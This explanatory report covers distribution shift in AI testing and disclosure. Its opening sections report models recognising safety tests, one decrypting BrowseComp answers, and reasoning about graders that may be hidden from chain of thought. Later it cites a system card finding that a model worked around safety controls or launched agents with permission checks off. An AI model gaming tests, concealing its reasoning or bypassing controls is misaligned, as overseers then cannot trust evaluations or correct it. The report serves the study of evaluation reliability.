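Recognising a test can also distort measures of a model's ability. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A right answer obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model would search the web on a user's behalf.

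### How often models suspect a test

Published rates of evaluation awareness measure different things. The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute used this method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They placed models in simulated research jobs at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety work. They counted a mention even if the model then went on as if the job were real, as it often did.

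Anthropic now also uses evidence from inside the model. As cheema reports, an investigator examines each transcript from an automated audit with interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into something readable, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the figure is also relevant to Fable 5.2.

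| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which internal readouts tied awareness of a test to a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Mentions of a possible test in sabotage scenarios | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release), with reasoning | The same | 17.1% |
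| OpenAI models in ChatGPT | Replies in real use with confirmed metagaming | about 0.03% |

The 43% is not the share of audits with misleading results. The readouts may have connected suspicion to a safer choice, a worse one, or one that made no difference to safety. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Even a count of mentions depends on how the test works. Souly and colleagues used software that can rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model refuses or becomes suspicious. Suppose a model mentions a test, the software rewinds, and the model doesn't mention it on the second attempt. The rate for that scenario is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 50% if the attempts are averaged, and 100% if any mention counts. The figures in the table are averages across attempts. The count also depends on access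 to the model's reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its chain of thought.

Asking a model to identify tests measures an ability it may not use unprompted. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real work by the institute's staff, and asked which was the test. When the simulated jobs copied ordinary work, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. When the jobs included an opportunity for sabotage, all the models did better, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation.

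Chinese models have shown this ability as well as American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found it in several leading Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. That score comes from the laboratory's own study and isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

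A drop in metagaming, where a model reasons about the grader in its chain of thought, can have more than one explanation. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to keep its reasoning about the grader out of its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on ways to distinguish these explanations. In a different test, where a high score had unwelcome consequences, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

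### More realistic tests

Many researchers want to make tests harder to recognise. A model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave differently in the two, so the assessor doesn't need to understand its motives. Souly and colleagues tried this by copying the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Sonnet 4.5 judged the result less test-like than the output of the standard software 74% of the time. OpenAI's replayed conversations came close to real ones on similar measures. OpenAI also built tests for long-running agents from failures it had observed in actual use, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. However, it was adding other safeguards at the time, which may explain some of the improvement.

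Better software can't make every test convincing. Some of the most important tests involve situations that models rarely or never meet in ordinary work, such as a chance to sabotage safety research, and a model can reasonably suspect that these are tests however realistic the details are. Souly and colleagues reply that such tasks would arouse the same suspicion if they arose in use, so the test would still be representative. This holds if the tasks are equally common in both settings. But a model that has spent weeks on genuine research inside a company would have evidence that its work is real, which a short simulation can't provide.

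Realistic details can also make a test less convincing. Hobbhahn describes a scenario meant to tell one of OpenAI's o4-mini models about its successor. The model kept responding that nothing called o4 or o5 existed and that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the testers rewrote the scenario to match.

Another approach is to give models less information about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of training data, but acknowledges that the case relies heavily on intuition. Filtering would not remove what models infer during training itself, and o3's awareness rose over training on tasks that were not about alignment.

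Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test. Their proposal concerns a model with hidden bad aims that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that its actions are real. Even a more convincing test may not make the model sure enough to misbehave, but doubt in real use could keep it well behaved. This restores overlap between the test and deployment distributions by changing deployment instead of the test. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a drawback. If agents make worse decisions in tests because they misjudge what someone is measuring, giving them the same doubts in real use could lead to the same mistakes there.

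### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can use interpretability to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, without imitating real use perfectly. They can keep the scenario fixed, suppress the features associated with tests and see whether behaviour changes. This estimates f_n − f_s, the part of the gap that they can't measure by counting how often the model mentions being tested, and it can work even if the model never writes down its suspicion.

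It is hard to know what the intervention did, because a feature that activates in tests may represent danger, fiction or unfamiliarity rather than testing, and suppressing it may leave the model with other ways to detect a test. To check the tool, researchers need to know how the model behaves when it classifies its situation as real use, which requires data from actual use. Developers also can't safely fix the problem by penalising every sign of test awareness that their tools detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against the chain of thought or internal probes may teach a model to avoid detection, and the same tools would then show a false improvement.

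### Weaker conclusions from behavioural tests

Until someone has measured the effect, an assessor can limit the claim to how the model behaves in tests it can recognise, even if it has passed 1,000 of them. Hobbhahn says that such tests now give a much weaker signal, though it is unclear how much weaker. He asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of runs if a model voices suspicion of being tested in 20%.

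A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the answer. A model voices suspicion in 200 of 1,000 tests and passes all of those. It fails 16 of the other 800. The raw failure rate is 1.6%. Suppose that suspicion always prevents failure, that real users never arouse it and that the tasks are otherwise alike:

| Silent runs in which the model secretly suspected a test | Failure rate in use |
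| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| Half | 4% |
| Nine in ten | 20% |

The objection to weaker conclusions is that they don't tell a developer what to do. A range of 2% to 20% may cover both a model that is fit for release and one that isn't, and readers soon skip a standard warning about evaluation awareness. A developer can at least adjust its verdict for uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

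A numerical range is more useful than a general warning because it identifies the missing fact, which here is how often the model suspects a test in runs where it doesn't say so. Realistic tests and evidence from the model's internals can both narrow the range, and a comparison with real use can check the result. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its own agents' behavior in tests and in production.

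## A supplier's declaration that asks about shift: IBM's FactSheets

A company that buys an AI system usually knows much less than its supplier about how the system was tested. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and their IBM colleagues (2018) proposed a standard set of questions that suppliers would answer in writing for their customers. One group of these questions covers distribution shift.

### A declaration of conformity for AI services

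The proposal copies the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard or technical regulation. Telecommunications and transport companies use these declarations, which are often voluntary and rest on the supplier's own tests. Certification is stricter because an outside body does the testing. In the United States, for example, manufacturers can declare for themselves that many consumer products comply with safety rules, but an approved laboratory must test children's products.

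Arnold and colleagues wanted each declaration to cover the whole service that a customer uses, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Suppose a service turns spoken English into written French by combining a speech recogniser with a translator. If the developers tested the translator on clean text, the recogniser's mistakes create a distribution shift inside the product, which separate tests of the two parts would not reveal.

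The questions fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models). The safety group follows Varshney's definition of safety as low risk and low epistemic uncertainty. Arnold and colleagues write that the main uncertainty in machine learning is "an unknown mismatch" between the training distribution and the one developers would ideally train on.

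The ideal distribution is usually the deployment distribution, but it can also represent a fairer world than the present one. If a bank's past and current lending decisions are both prejudiced, the past decisions may closely resemble the current ones and still be a bad basis for training. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat bias as another mismatch between distributions.

### The questions on drift

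The questions about shift appear under the heading "Concept Drift", although they also cover changes in the mix of inputs. In shortened form, they are:

| Question for the supplier | What a full answer would tell a buyer |
| --- | --- |
| What performance do you expect on data with a different distribution, and what did your tests show? | How much the error rate could change if the buyer's inputs differ from the test |
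| Does the system change its behaviour in response to new data, and does a person oversee this? | Whether the system in use is still the one that the supplier tested |
| How do you test and monitor for drift? | How long a fall in accuracy could go unnoticed |
| How can someone check the output after you add new data? | Whether an update has broken something that used to work |
| Can the service compare training data with usage data and alert the user to differences? | Whether the buyer's own inputs resemble the training data |
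| Do you test the service periodically, and how have the results changed? | Whether the published figures are still current |

The answers are most useful together. Suppose a fingerprint lock alerts its owner that 20% of scans now come from a new type of sensor. The supplier's tests show that the lock wrongly rejects 6% of people on the old sensor and 40% on the new one. The owner can then expect it to wrongly reject about 13% of people overall. This estimate requires both the alert and the tests, because the alert alone would show that the scans had changed but not how the change affects the error rate.

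Comparing training and usage data can't reveal a pure concept shift, but periodic testing can if the supplier uses fresh cases with correct answers.

### A fictitious fingerprint service

Arnold and colleagues completed the form for two invented services. The first checks fingerprints for electronic locks. The lock sends an image and an identity number, the service reports whether they match, and the door opens if they do.

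The supplier tested the service on images from a public fingerprint competition. The false match and false rejection rates are both 3.7% at the threshold where they are equal. The service rejects 6.0% of the right fingerprints when the threshold lets at most 1% of wrong ones match, and 12.4% when the threshold is strict enough to stop every wrong one in the test. The supplier does not state which threshold its customers get. It also trained the system on images from the same series of competitions, so good results on this test are weak evidence of how well the service works on other images.

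In its answer on drift, the supplier admits that images from other types of sensor will lead to "extremely poor performance" and says it expects worse results for people with frequent cuts on their hands. In another answer, it expects the same for manual workers and children. It gives no figures for any of these cases. It looked for differences between groups of people and found none, but it tested only its own employees and other office workers in the same building, a sample that probably contained few or no manual workers.

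The supplier answers "Proprietary" on monitoring for drift and "No" on whether the service can compare training data with usage data. The supplier has added no new data so far but plans to retrain the next version on customers' images, which it stores only if the user complains and agrees to their use. People the lock wrongly rejects have a reason to complain, but an intruder it wrongly admits does not, so the new training data would contain many false rejections and hardly any false matches.

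Once a quarter, an employee visits customers and tests the service on a few people. If "a few" means five and the rejection rate has doubled from 6% to 12%, there is a 53% chance that the lock accepts all five. The supplier keeps the results of these visits confidential. Its last comment on drift is that the general characteristics of fingerprints do not change over time, but this does not cover a customer changing its sensors or hiring different people.

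Even so, some buyers could decide based on these answers. A building firm should look for another product, and so should a lock maker that uses a different type of sensor. A call centre with the right sensors could reasonably start a trial. If it has 500 employees who resemble the people in the test, and the threshold allows 1% false matches, it should expect the lock to reject about 30 of them on their first attempt each morning.

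A warehouse where 30% of the staff do manual work could not decide about the lock. If the lock rejects 6% of the office staff and between 6% and 100% of the manual workers, the overall rejection rate is between 6% and 34%. The warehouse could narrow this range itself by testing the lock on 100 of its manual workers. If the lock rejected 20 of them, the 95% interval for manual workers would be about 13% to 29%, and the overall rate would be between 8% and 13%.

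The second invented service forecasts which topics will become popular on social media. Its supplier answers "N/A" when asked about performance on different data, because the service builds a new model for every query. But each new model still predicts the future from past data, and the two may differ. In an earlier answer, the supplier warns that biases in social media data can change with the seasons, outside events and the platforms' users. A buyer who read only the answers on drift would miss this warning.

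### Weaknesses and the authors' replies

A declaration of conformity needs a standard. Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard for testing how well a system copes with shift, although they thought every testing protocol should include such a test. Without a standard, suppliers could report that they had tested for shift whether they tried one similar sensor or 20 different ones. Arnold and colleagues say that suppliers can refer to standard protocols once these exist. They also argue that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, because they may pick ones that make the product look good.

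In the meantime, they recommend publishing demographic information about the training and test data, with results for each group. This could expose a problem with children's fingerprints, but it would not reveal that all the images came from one type of sensor.

Suppliers also don't have to give any numbers. They can skip questions that don't apply and withhold details for competitive reasons. Arnold and colleagues expect real suppliers to answer in much more detail than their invented ones, and they limit how much a supplier can keep secret. For example, a company that hides the details of its fraud detection algorithm should still be able to name the general type and provide sample outputs. Similarly, a company could keep its method of monitoring drift secret but publish how long it took to detect past problems.

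The proposal was also voluntary. Arnold and colleagues thought that suppliers and customers needed time to agree on the questions, and that compulsory outside checks could stifle a young industry. They expected competition to encourage disclosure, as it had with Energy Star labels for efficient appliances. They also hoped to prevent a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they pay an average price and the sellers of good products leave. They acknowledged the counter-argument that industry's participation should not hinder legislation. Medical and European rules now require some disclosures.

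None of these replies solves the problem of unknown shifts. A supplier can warn customers about manual workers and other sensors only because it has thought of them, but the main uncertainty Arnold and colleagues describe is a mismatch nobody knows about. Suppliers are asked to list the uses they have tested and those they consider unsuitable, but not to estimate how much actual use falls into neither group.

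The proposal includes two ways to discover such a shift after release. One is to compare training data with usage data. The other is for customers to compare the service's performance in use with a permanent record of results, which the supplier can add to but not delete from. Both depend on the supplier or the customer collecting the necessary data, and both may reveal the shift only after it has caused harm.

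### How fully developers complete such documents

Other researchers proposed similar documents at about the same time. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from, its main characteristics, its possible biases and its suggested uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. A buyer who wants to assess shift needs both, since a datasheet can describe the training distribution and a model card can describe the test distribution. The FactSheets questions on monitoring and usage data also cover the deployment distribution.

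Model cards became the usual format on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but many are incomplete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on the site. Developers had disclosed the training datasets for only 14% of them and reported information about bias for 18%. A buyer who doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't compare that data with the inputs the model will receive.

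Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards from the same site. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% listed unsuitable uses, but the safety information was often superficial. The cards had 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about usage, which makes models hard to compare.

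Mamirov and colleagues also designed a scoring scheme for such documents and used language models to apply it to 50 AI models. The scheme gives safety tests and critical risks 45 of the 100 points. It has no item for distribution shift or drift, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning either. The nearest item, unsuitable uses, is worth three points.

The most downloaded models do somewhat better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields specifically about safety. However, many developers wrote only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing their tests, the failures they had observed or the conditions that make the model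 less safe. A buyer can't tell from such a warning whether its own use is riskier than what the developer tested.

Many developers also train their models on the output of other models, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A buyer may therefore not know whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from its own developer's training or from another company's model, or which company's tests are relevant.

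These results are also evidence about Arnold and colleagues' hope that competition would reward disclosure. Among the 500 models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords the documents contained. The company that developed the model was a better predictor. But an earlier study, described in *Learning From the Best* (2026), found that the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. The two findings are compatible, because Chae and colleagues compared only popular models and counted keywords rather than judging quality. Neither study shows that good documentation attracts users, since large companies may have both more users and more staff to write documents.

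A machine-readable form can still lack useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined about 97,500 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. The automatically generated files always had the required structure but often lacked information specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks.

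A complete document can also describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for complete documentation as evidence that their evaluations were good. Developers may also report problems selectively; *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers chose which ethical issues to document. The fingerprint supplier, by contrast, warns frankly about some users but gives no measurements to accompany the warnings.

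### The drift questions applied to a 2026 system card

The largest AI companies publish much longer documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has more than 200 pages. A buyer would probably start with the summary and introduction. The table applies the FactSheets questions to the first 14 pages and adds later sections from the table of contents where they are relevant:

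| Question | Information in the card | Result for pages 1–14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on different data | Output quality varies by language (p. 11; multilingual tests from p. 199). Safety instructions on claude.ai improved responses to harmful requests (p. 3). | Partly answered |
| Changes in response to new data | The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 (p. 11). Unless otherwise stated, the tests used the final versions (p. 12). | Partly answered |
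| Monitoring for drift | Monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around restrictions (pp. 3–4; details from p. 94). | Partly answered |
| Checks after adding new data | Anthropic compares the new model with earlier ones and reports where it is worse (pp. 3–4). | Answered |
| Comparison of training and usage data, with alerts | Related sections cover blind spots in the automated audit (p. 106) and the reliability of the alignment assessment (p. 127). | Left open |
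| Periodic testing | Anthropic commits to regular evaluations against thresholds for catastrophic risk (p. 14). | Partly answered |

Some of this is useful to a buyer. A tax adviser who knows that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026 can supply any rules that have changed since then. Companies that build products on the model can learn from the result for claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, that they should not expect equally good responses to harmful requests if they leave out Anthropic's safety instructions.

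The answer on checks after new data is the most complete, partly because Anthropic includes unfavourable results. For example, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models (p. 3). It was also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low (p. 4).

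The monitoring results are harder to apply elsewhere because they come from use inside Anthropic, and customers may give the model different tasks and permissions. The model worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (p. 4). A single figure also can't show whether the rate is rising or falling, which is what the question on drift is about.

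The promise of regular evaluations concerns catastrophic risks, so a hospital or law firm cannot learn from it how often anyone will retest the model on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, only ten weeks after the date of the card. Under Arnold and colleagues' proposal, any change to a service would require a new version of its declaration.

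OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's, answers two of the questions more directly. On performance with different data, OpenAI tested whether Astra could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data (section 5.1.1). This deliberately tests Astra under shift, although human attackers may differ from both attacking models. On monitoring, OpenAI says it keeps tracking Astra's performance in its safety categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards accordingly (section 4.1.1). It also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' tasks involve tools (section 1).

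OpenAI's card also has a dated list of changes, much like the version history Arnold and colleagues wanted. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. But on 9 September, it had removed a chart comparing metrics in order to reduce confusion. That would have broken Arnold and colleagues' rule against removing results.

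Neither a list of changes nor a series of cards is enough to show how a product's performance has changed over time. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change (section 4.1.1). The new scores it reports for older models come from the latest versions of those models. A buyer who sees a different score from the one published at launch therefore can't tell whether the model has changed or only the test.

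## What medical and European rules require developers to disclose

A supplier completing IBM's voluntary form could answer "Proprietary" to a question about drift. A regulator can refuse to accept that answer. In the United States, medical device law and a certification scheme for health record software both affect what developers disclose about distribution shift. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act. The table gives the position in early December 2026:

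| Rules | Status | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US change control plans for medical devices | In force | Optional, but a manufacturer must follow an authorised plan to benefit from it |
| US guidance on describing patients and monitoring AI devices | Draft published in January 2025 | Recommendations |
| US "source attributes" for predictive tools in health records | In force until 28 December 2026, then repealed | Binding on certified software |
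| AI Act duties on high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding once they apply |
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Binding |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Available since July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance |

### Changes to medical devices that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, this slows retraining on newer or more varied patients, which is one of the main remedies for shift. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without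 applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current recommendations for AI.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

1. The planned modifications. Each should be specific enough to test and should keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether a change will reach every customer or only one site.
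2. The method for developing, validating and releasing them. This covers where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep training and test data apart, and what results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of their impact. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and considers how several changes might interact.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more cases. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs another review before advertising this, because the plan did not include it.

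The protection depends on the choice of test data. Suppose a plan allows the release of any retrained sepsis alarm that catches at least 60% of cases in a reserved sample from three hospitals. A new version catches 62% of those cases but only 40% at a fourth hospital. It passes, and the fourth hospital receives it. Requiring tests of each version on recent patients from every site would prevent this, but the manufacturer proposes the tests and the FDA decides case by case whether they are good enough.

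An approved plan for changing a device doesn't require anyone to look for a distribution shift. The law requires the device to be safe and effective even without the planned changes, so the manufacturer doesn't have to make them.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 deals more directly with what a test covered. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their training and test data, which patients and sites the data came from, and how those patients compare with the ones the device is intended for. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups, planning how to monitor performance after sale, and giving users a model card. These recommendations are not binding, though the FDA can make monitoring a condition of authorising a particular device.

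### Source attributes in health record software

Many predictive tools in hospital record systems do not go through the FDA's device review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) covers some of them through its certification scheme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

In a final rule, ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, have had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Several of the attributes concern shift:

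| Source attribute, in shortened form | What a hospital can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Situations and populations where users should be cautious | Known limits of the tool |
| "Relevance of training data to intended deployed setting" | Whether the developer compared the training distribution with the hospital's |
| Place, method and conductor of any external validation | Whether anyone tested the tool away from its original data |
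| Validity on data from the training source, and on data from elsewhere | How much performance fell in a new place |
| How, and how often, the developer monitors validity | How long a later fall could go unnoticed |
| Validity in local data | Whether the tool works on the hospital's own patients |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | How soon a remedy might arrive |

The two validity figures are especially useful side by side, because an average would hide the difference between them. If an alarm has an AUC of 0.83 on data from the training source and 0.70 elsewhere, a hospital should not expect 0.83.

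However, developers may mark several of these attributes as unavailable, including external validation, local validity and the update schedule. A developer that has never tested its tool elsewhere can therefore comply by saying so. The hospital then knows that nobody has measured the effect of moving the tool, which is more informative than silence, but the rule does not require anyone to run the missing test.

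The rule also requires developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply and to publish a summary of how they do it. If another company supplies the tool, the health record software must let the hospital record the attributes, but the software's developer doesn't have to find them out.

### The decision to remove them

ONC proposed removing the source attributes in December 2025 (ONC, 2025). Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule ends the duties to supply and update the attributes and to manage the tools' risks.

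The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the proposal in a letter that lists and answers ONC's four reasons for it. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that rival companies outside the certification scheme don't have to meet the requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. ONC also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.

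This is weak evidence that the attributes were useless. They had applied for less than a year, which left little time to study their use and publish the results. Doctors and nurses at the bedside may also be the wrong readers to count. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments opposed removal, and some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety.

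California's evidence is not conclusive either. An inquiry that its attorney general began in 2022 found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances and knew little about the models they bought. That inquiry began before the attributes existed, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not that the attributes met the need. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. But the respondents were members of an organisation that promotes model cards, and people who value transparency may not use a document that provides it. Neither side cites a case in which a source attribute changed a purchase or prevented a failure.

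The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A company that sells an alarm separately from the health record can avoid duties that apply to an identical alarm inside it. California replies that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so the certification standard influences the whole market. Developers inside the scheme are still at a disadvantage. Extending the duty to their rivals would also have removed that disadvantage, and hospitals would have kept the information, but ONC could not do this through a voluntary scheme.

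The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. The rule makes many other changes, so the source attributes account for only part of the savings. Some of the work will move to hospitals. Each organisation that uses Epic's sepsis alarm may now have to negotiate for information that Epic could have written once for all of them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put all 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, request them again after every update, and monitor the tools themselves. Small rural hospitals probably won't have the bargaining power and staff to do that, though large hospital groups may.

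The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record developers, welcomed several of the final changes without mentioning the source attributes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14 in the end.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act applies its main disclosure duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices as well as AI used in areas such as hiring and credit. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for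 AI in regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards they need before the duties apply.

Four articles of the Act matter most for shift:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will work.
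- Article 13 requires instructions for use. These must give the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they also give results for particular groups and information about the data.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings.
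- Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on performance after sale, following a written plan.

Article 10 comes closest to legally requiring developers to account for covariate shift. A company that trains an alarm on data from large university hospitals and sells it to small clinics would have to show that its data took the clinics into account. But this duty depends on the alarm's intended purpose, which the company defines. The company can therefore reduce the amount of data it needs by declaring the alarm suitable only for university hospitals. This is legitimate, and safe if clinics respect the limit, much like excluding floods from a driverless car's operating domain.

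Article 13 covers known or foreseeable circumstances, so the instructions, like IBM's form, can leave out mismatches that nobody has thought of. The Act deals with those mainly through monitoring after sale. Article 26 also requires hospitals and other users to monitor the system according to its instructions, and to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

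The Act has a counterpart to the American change control plan. A developer can change a learning system without a new assessment if the original documentation specified the change and the first assessment covered it. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the Act also requires the instructions to describe these planned changes.

The duties may never apply to medical devices in this form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. It argued that device law already covers many of the same requirements. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence, monitor devices after sale, and report a statistically significant rise in some kinds of less serious incident. But it has no equivalent of Article 10's wording on the setting in which a system is used.

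### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. The code's chapter on safety applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

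A company that follows this chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time of release. Several required parts of the report are relevant to shift. The company describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. It also documents its tests, which must have external validity, meaning the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The company must also try to keep the model from hiding its abilities during tests, which is one of the problems that evaluation awareness creates.

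The company then explains why it considers the risks acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its case for release assumes the model can't run programs without human approval. If the company later removes the need for approval, it has to update the report. None of the other rules so plainly requires a developer to state what would invalidate its safety argument.

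A company must also update the report if the model's use changes materially, or if a serious incident undermines the original reasoning. It must generally update the report on its most capable model on the market at least every six months. To notice such changes, it monitors the model after release. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding faults and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. The company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

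The code names only four risks that every safety report must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a chatbot gave worse medical advice after an update, the report would not have to mention it. Most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI forecast by replaying old conversations would also fall outside these four risks.

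A separate chapter covers information for companies that build products on a model. They can learn the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. This information helps a hospital supplier that adapts a chatbot for patients, but it does not include a failure rate for patients' questions.

### One alarm under each set of rules

A hypothetical company trains a sepsis alarm at three hospitals and tests it at a fourth, where it catches 60% of cases. The company then sells the alarm to ten other hospitals. At one of these, patients are sicker and the alarm catches only 50% of cases. In this example, the alarm counts as a medical device in both the United States and Europe, and is also part of certified software in the United States. The table includes the FDA's recommendations as well as its binding rules.

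| Rules | Before sale | To users | After accuracy falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA | Test results, a description of the patients and any change control plan | Intended use, test results, known limits and a note that a plan exists | A report if a malfunction may have contributed to death or serious injury, or could do so if it recurred; revised labelling after retraining |
| US certification until 28 December 2026 | A public summary of risk management | 31 source attributes | Updated attributes where necessary |
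| US certification afterwards | Nothing about the alarm's validity | Only what the contract requires | Only what the contract requires |
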